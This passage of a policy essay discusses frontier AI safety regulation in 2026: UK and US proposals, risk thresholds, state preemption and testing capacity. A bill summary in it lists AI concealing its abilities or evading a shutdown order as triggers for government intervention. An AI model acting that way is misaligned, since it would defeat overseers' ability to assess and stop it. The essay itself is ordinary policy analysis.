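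The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on companies' cooperation. The committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee early access to a model, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. AISI doesn't want to mandate requirements, and the committee stressed that it is not a regulator. Ministers would therefore have to change its role or give the job of mandating requirements to another body. If AISI became a regulator, companies may tell it less than they would tell a research partner.

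The government is free to reject the committee's recommendations. The committee's report estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but the summary gives no figure for how much risk is worth accepting in return.

A British regulator would also have limited power, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. It could keep a dangerous model off the British market, but an attacker abroad could still use the model against Britain.

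### Whether anyone has named a number

| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Procedure and time | Who would test | After a breach | Acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, national laboratories, and security and health agencies | Joint work, tested against real incidents, within six months | Federal examiners inside the companies | Liability and penalties for defence contractors | None |
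| Letter to the Senate | The federal government | A law from Congress, no deadline | Independent evaluators and auditors | Standards must be enforceable, no penalty named | None |
| Microsoft | Governments | Legislation, then standards that build on industry practice | Companies, third parties and government | Steps from more testing to limits on computing power | None in its summary |
| House of Commons committee | The UK government, accountable to Parliament | Legislation in the short and medium term | Independent verifiers, with legal access to models | Power to restrict or halt deployment | None in its summary |

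Some bills in Congress contain numerical thresholds. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, and so does a bill that Anthropic has proposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

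A House bill described in *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, uses lower figures. The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to shut down or slow a model. Possible triggers include AI conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and attempts by an AI to conceal its abilities or evade a shutdown order.

Like SB 53, all of these figures specify the severity of the harm but not its probability. The figures in the kill-switch bill apply only after people have died or lost money, although the bill's other triggers could apply earlier. A complete limit would specify both severity and probability. For example, it could prohibit a company from adding more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people.

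Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that another bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The ban would set the tolerance for superintelligence at zero, so nobody would have to choose a probability, but somebody would still have to decide which test results show that a model is superintelligent.

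Legislators may be right to leave the number to an agency, which can consult experts and revise it more easily. But unless the law requires the agency to choose and publish a number, the agency can issue a long list of required safeguards without stating how much risk remains.

### Where federal legislation stood in December 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December, despite several attempts in the autumn. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft under negotiation would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett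 and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before November's elections as "essentially shut".

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to FedScoop, the bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers to submit information about their systems to it. The bill did not pass the Senate in September.

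Unlike the hazard-level plan, that bill would have the government gather evidence before writing lasting rules. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the programme's test results, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The hazard levels would come sooner but rest on less evidence.

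Other members of Congress have set out principles or new drafts. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed compulsory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In late November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the prospects for federal legislation in the next few months looked "grim", though far from hopeless. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

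### The White House's secret test

The White House prefers voluntary arrangements. In June, three months before the accord with six companies, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the details of its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not published the document or the measures testers would use, or said when companies would start. The review concerns models' hacking abilities. It reportedly leaves out open models, even though these are the hardest to control after release (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

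Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained about the administration's "opaque standards" in a letter described in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House's testing framework was still secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

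The government could publish its limit and keep only the test questions secret. There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, since a company could otherwise train its model on them and some questions may draw on classified knowledge. While the limit is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two companies alike, or whether they have a fixed limit at all.

### Whether federal law should override the states

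A federal law could set a floor that states may exceed, or it could replace state laws entirely. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) favours replacement, arguing that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a floor because it fears that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

As a compromise, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law on only three specific functions and left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Hashim and colleagues report that a revised version, outlined on 19 November, includes a federal floor. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a more capable successor without human help.

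California may soon go further than any federal draft. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom and released on 18 November recommends that the state be able to "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators on its recommendations starting in January. A cap would have to apply to something measurable. One idea is to limit the share of a company's computing power used for research and development, which an inspector could check more easily than the chance of a catastrophe.

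If Congress overrode state laws without setting limits of its own, companies would choose their thresholds under even fewer checks than now. If it left the states free to set limits, companies would probably build their models to suit the strictest large state, and Californians would in effect choose the limit for everyone else. A federal floor would keep a check on companies, but a large state could still set a stricter limit that applied in effect to the whole country. States would have less reason to do so if the floor were strict enough.

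### Whether public testers could do the job

Government testers have some of the access they need. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. But CAISI's agreements are voluntary, as are those of Britain's AISI. A company that expects a bad result could delay access or withdraw, and it would have more reason to do so if the standard were compulsory. Testers therefore need a legal right of access by the time a binding limit takes effect.

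Release is also often too late to begin testing. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that risks now emerge while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Unlike a test shortly before release, resident examiners could address these risks as they emerge.

Methods may take longer to develop than legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements of one plan for a federal framework depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". These include ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expected the work to take several years.

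Six months therefore seems very short for setting a full set of hazard levels, especially since American nuclear regulators needed more than six years to set their safety goals. The agencies could probably produce a first version for cyberattacks, where good tests exist. For biological weapons and loss of control, they would have to rely largely on verbal descriptions, and might borrow the companies' own to save time. An early scale could still be useful if the agencies labelled those parts as provisional and set a date for replacing them.

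**Staff** are a further constraint. According to Roll Call, a House bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, plus licence fees from private verification bodies, and let it pay technical experts more. If CAISI spent half of the $100 million on staff, at $400,000 each including overheads, it could employ 125 people. It could then put ten examiners in each of six companies and have 65 people left to develop tests. But the bill would also end CAISI's powers after three years, which would make it harder to recruit good people or stand up to a company that could wait for them to expire. The bill also asks CAISI to write voluntary standards, so the money would pay for measurement, but CAISI would have no power to set a limit.

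Congress hasn't settled which agency should do the work. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give it to the Department of Energy, the kill-switch bill to the Department of Homeland Security, and Anthropic's proposal to the Department of Commerce. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) describes another bill that would create an evaluation programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration.

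The nuclear agency knows things about weapons that an ordinary laboratory may not, and NIST has more experience of writing standards. But few people can do this work, and several competing programmes would spread them thinly. The hazard-level plan sensibly brings the agencies together, but it doesn't specify which of them would decide if they disagreed about a level.

### A limit for every country

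On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A global framework would address a weakness in all the national proposals. People everywhere bear the risk from a model, but only one country's government controls its developer. According to the article on the kill-switch bill, other governments are increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over American models used around the world.

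Governments missed a similar deadline for shared risk thresholds between the Seoul and Paris summits. A worldwide agreement would be harder because it would need the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The UN could offer a forum and perhaps an independent panel of scientists, but it cannot inspect a company without the consent of that company's government.

Countries could start by aligning how they measure risk. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on compatible tests, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and recognise each other's assessments where the methods are equivalent. Two governments could then apply different limits to the same test result. Companies would not have to repeat tests in every country, and each government could see how much more risk others accept, which it would need to know before negotiating a common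 minimum standard.

The British committee is working towards a treaty on a similar timetable to the UN's. It has asked for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. Britain would be in a stronger position to propose a limit to other countries if it had set its own by then.
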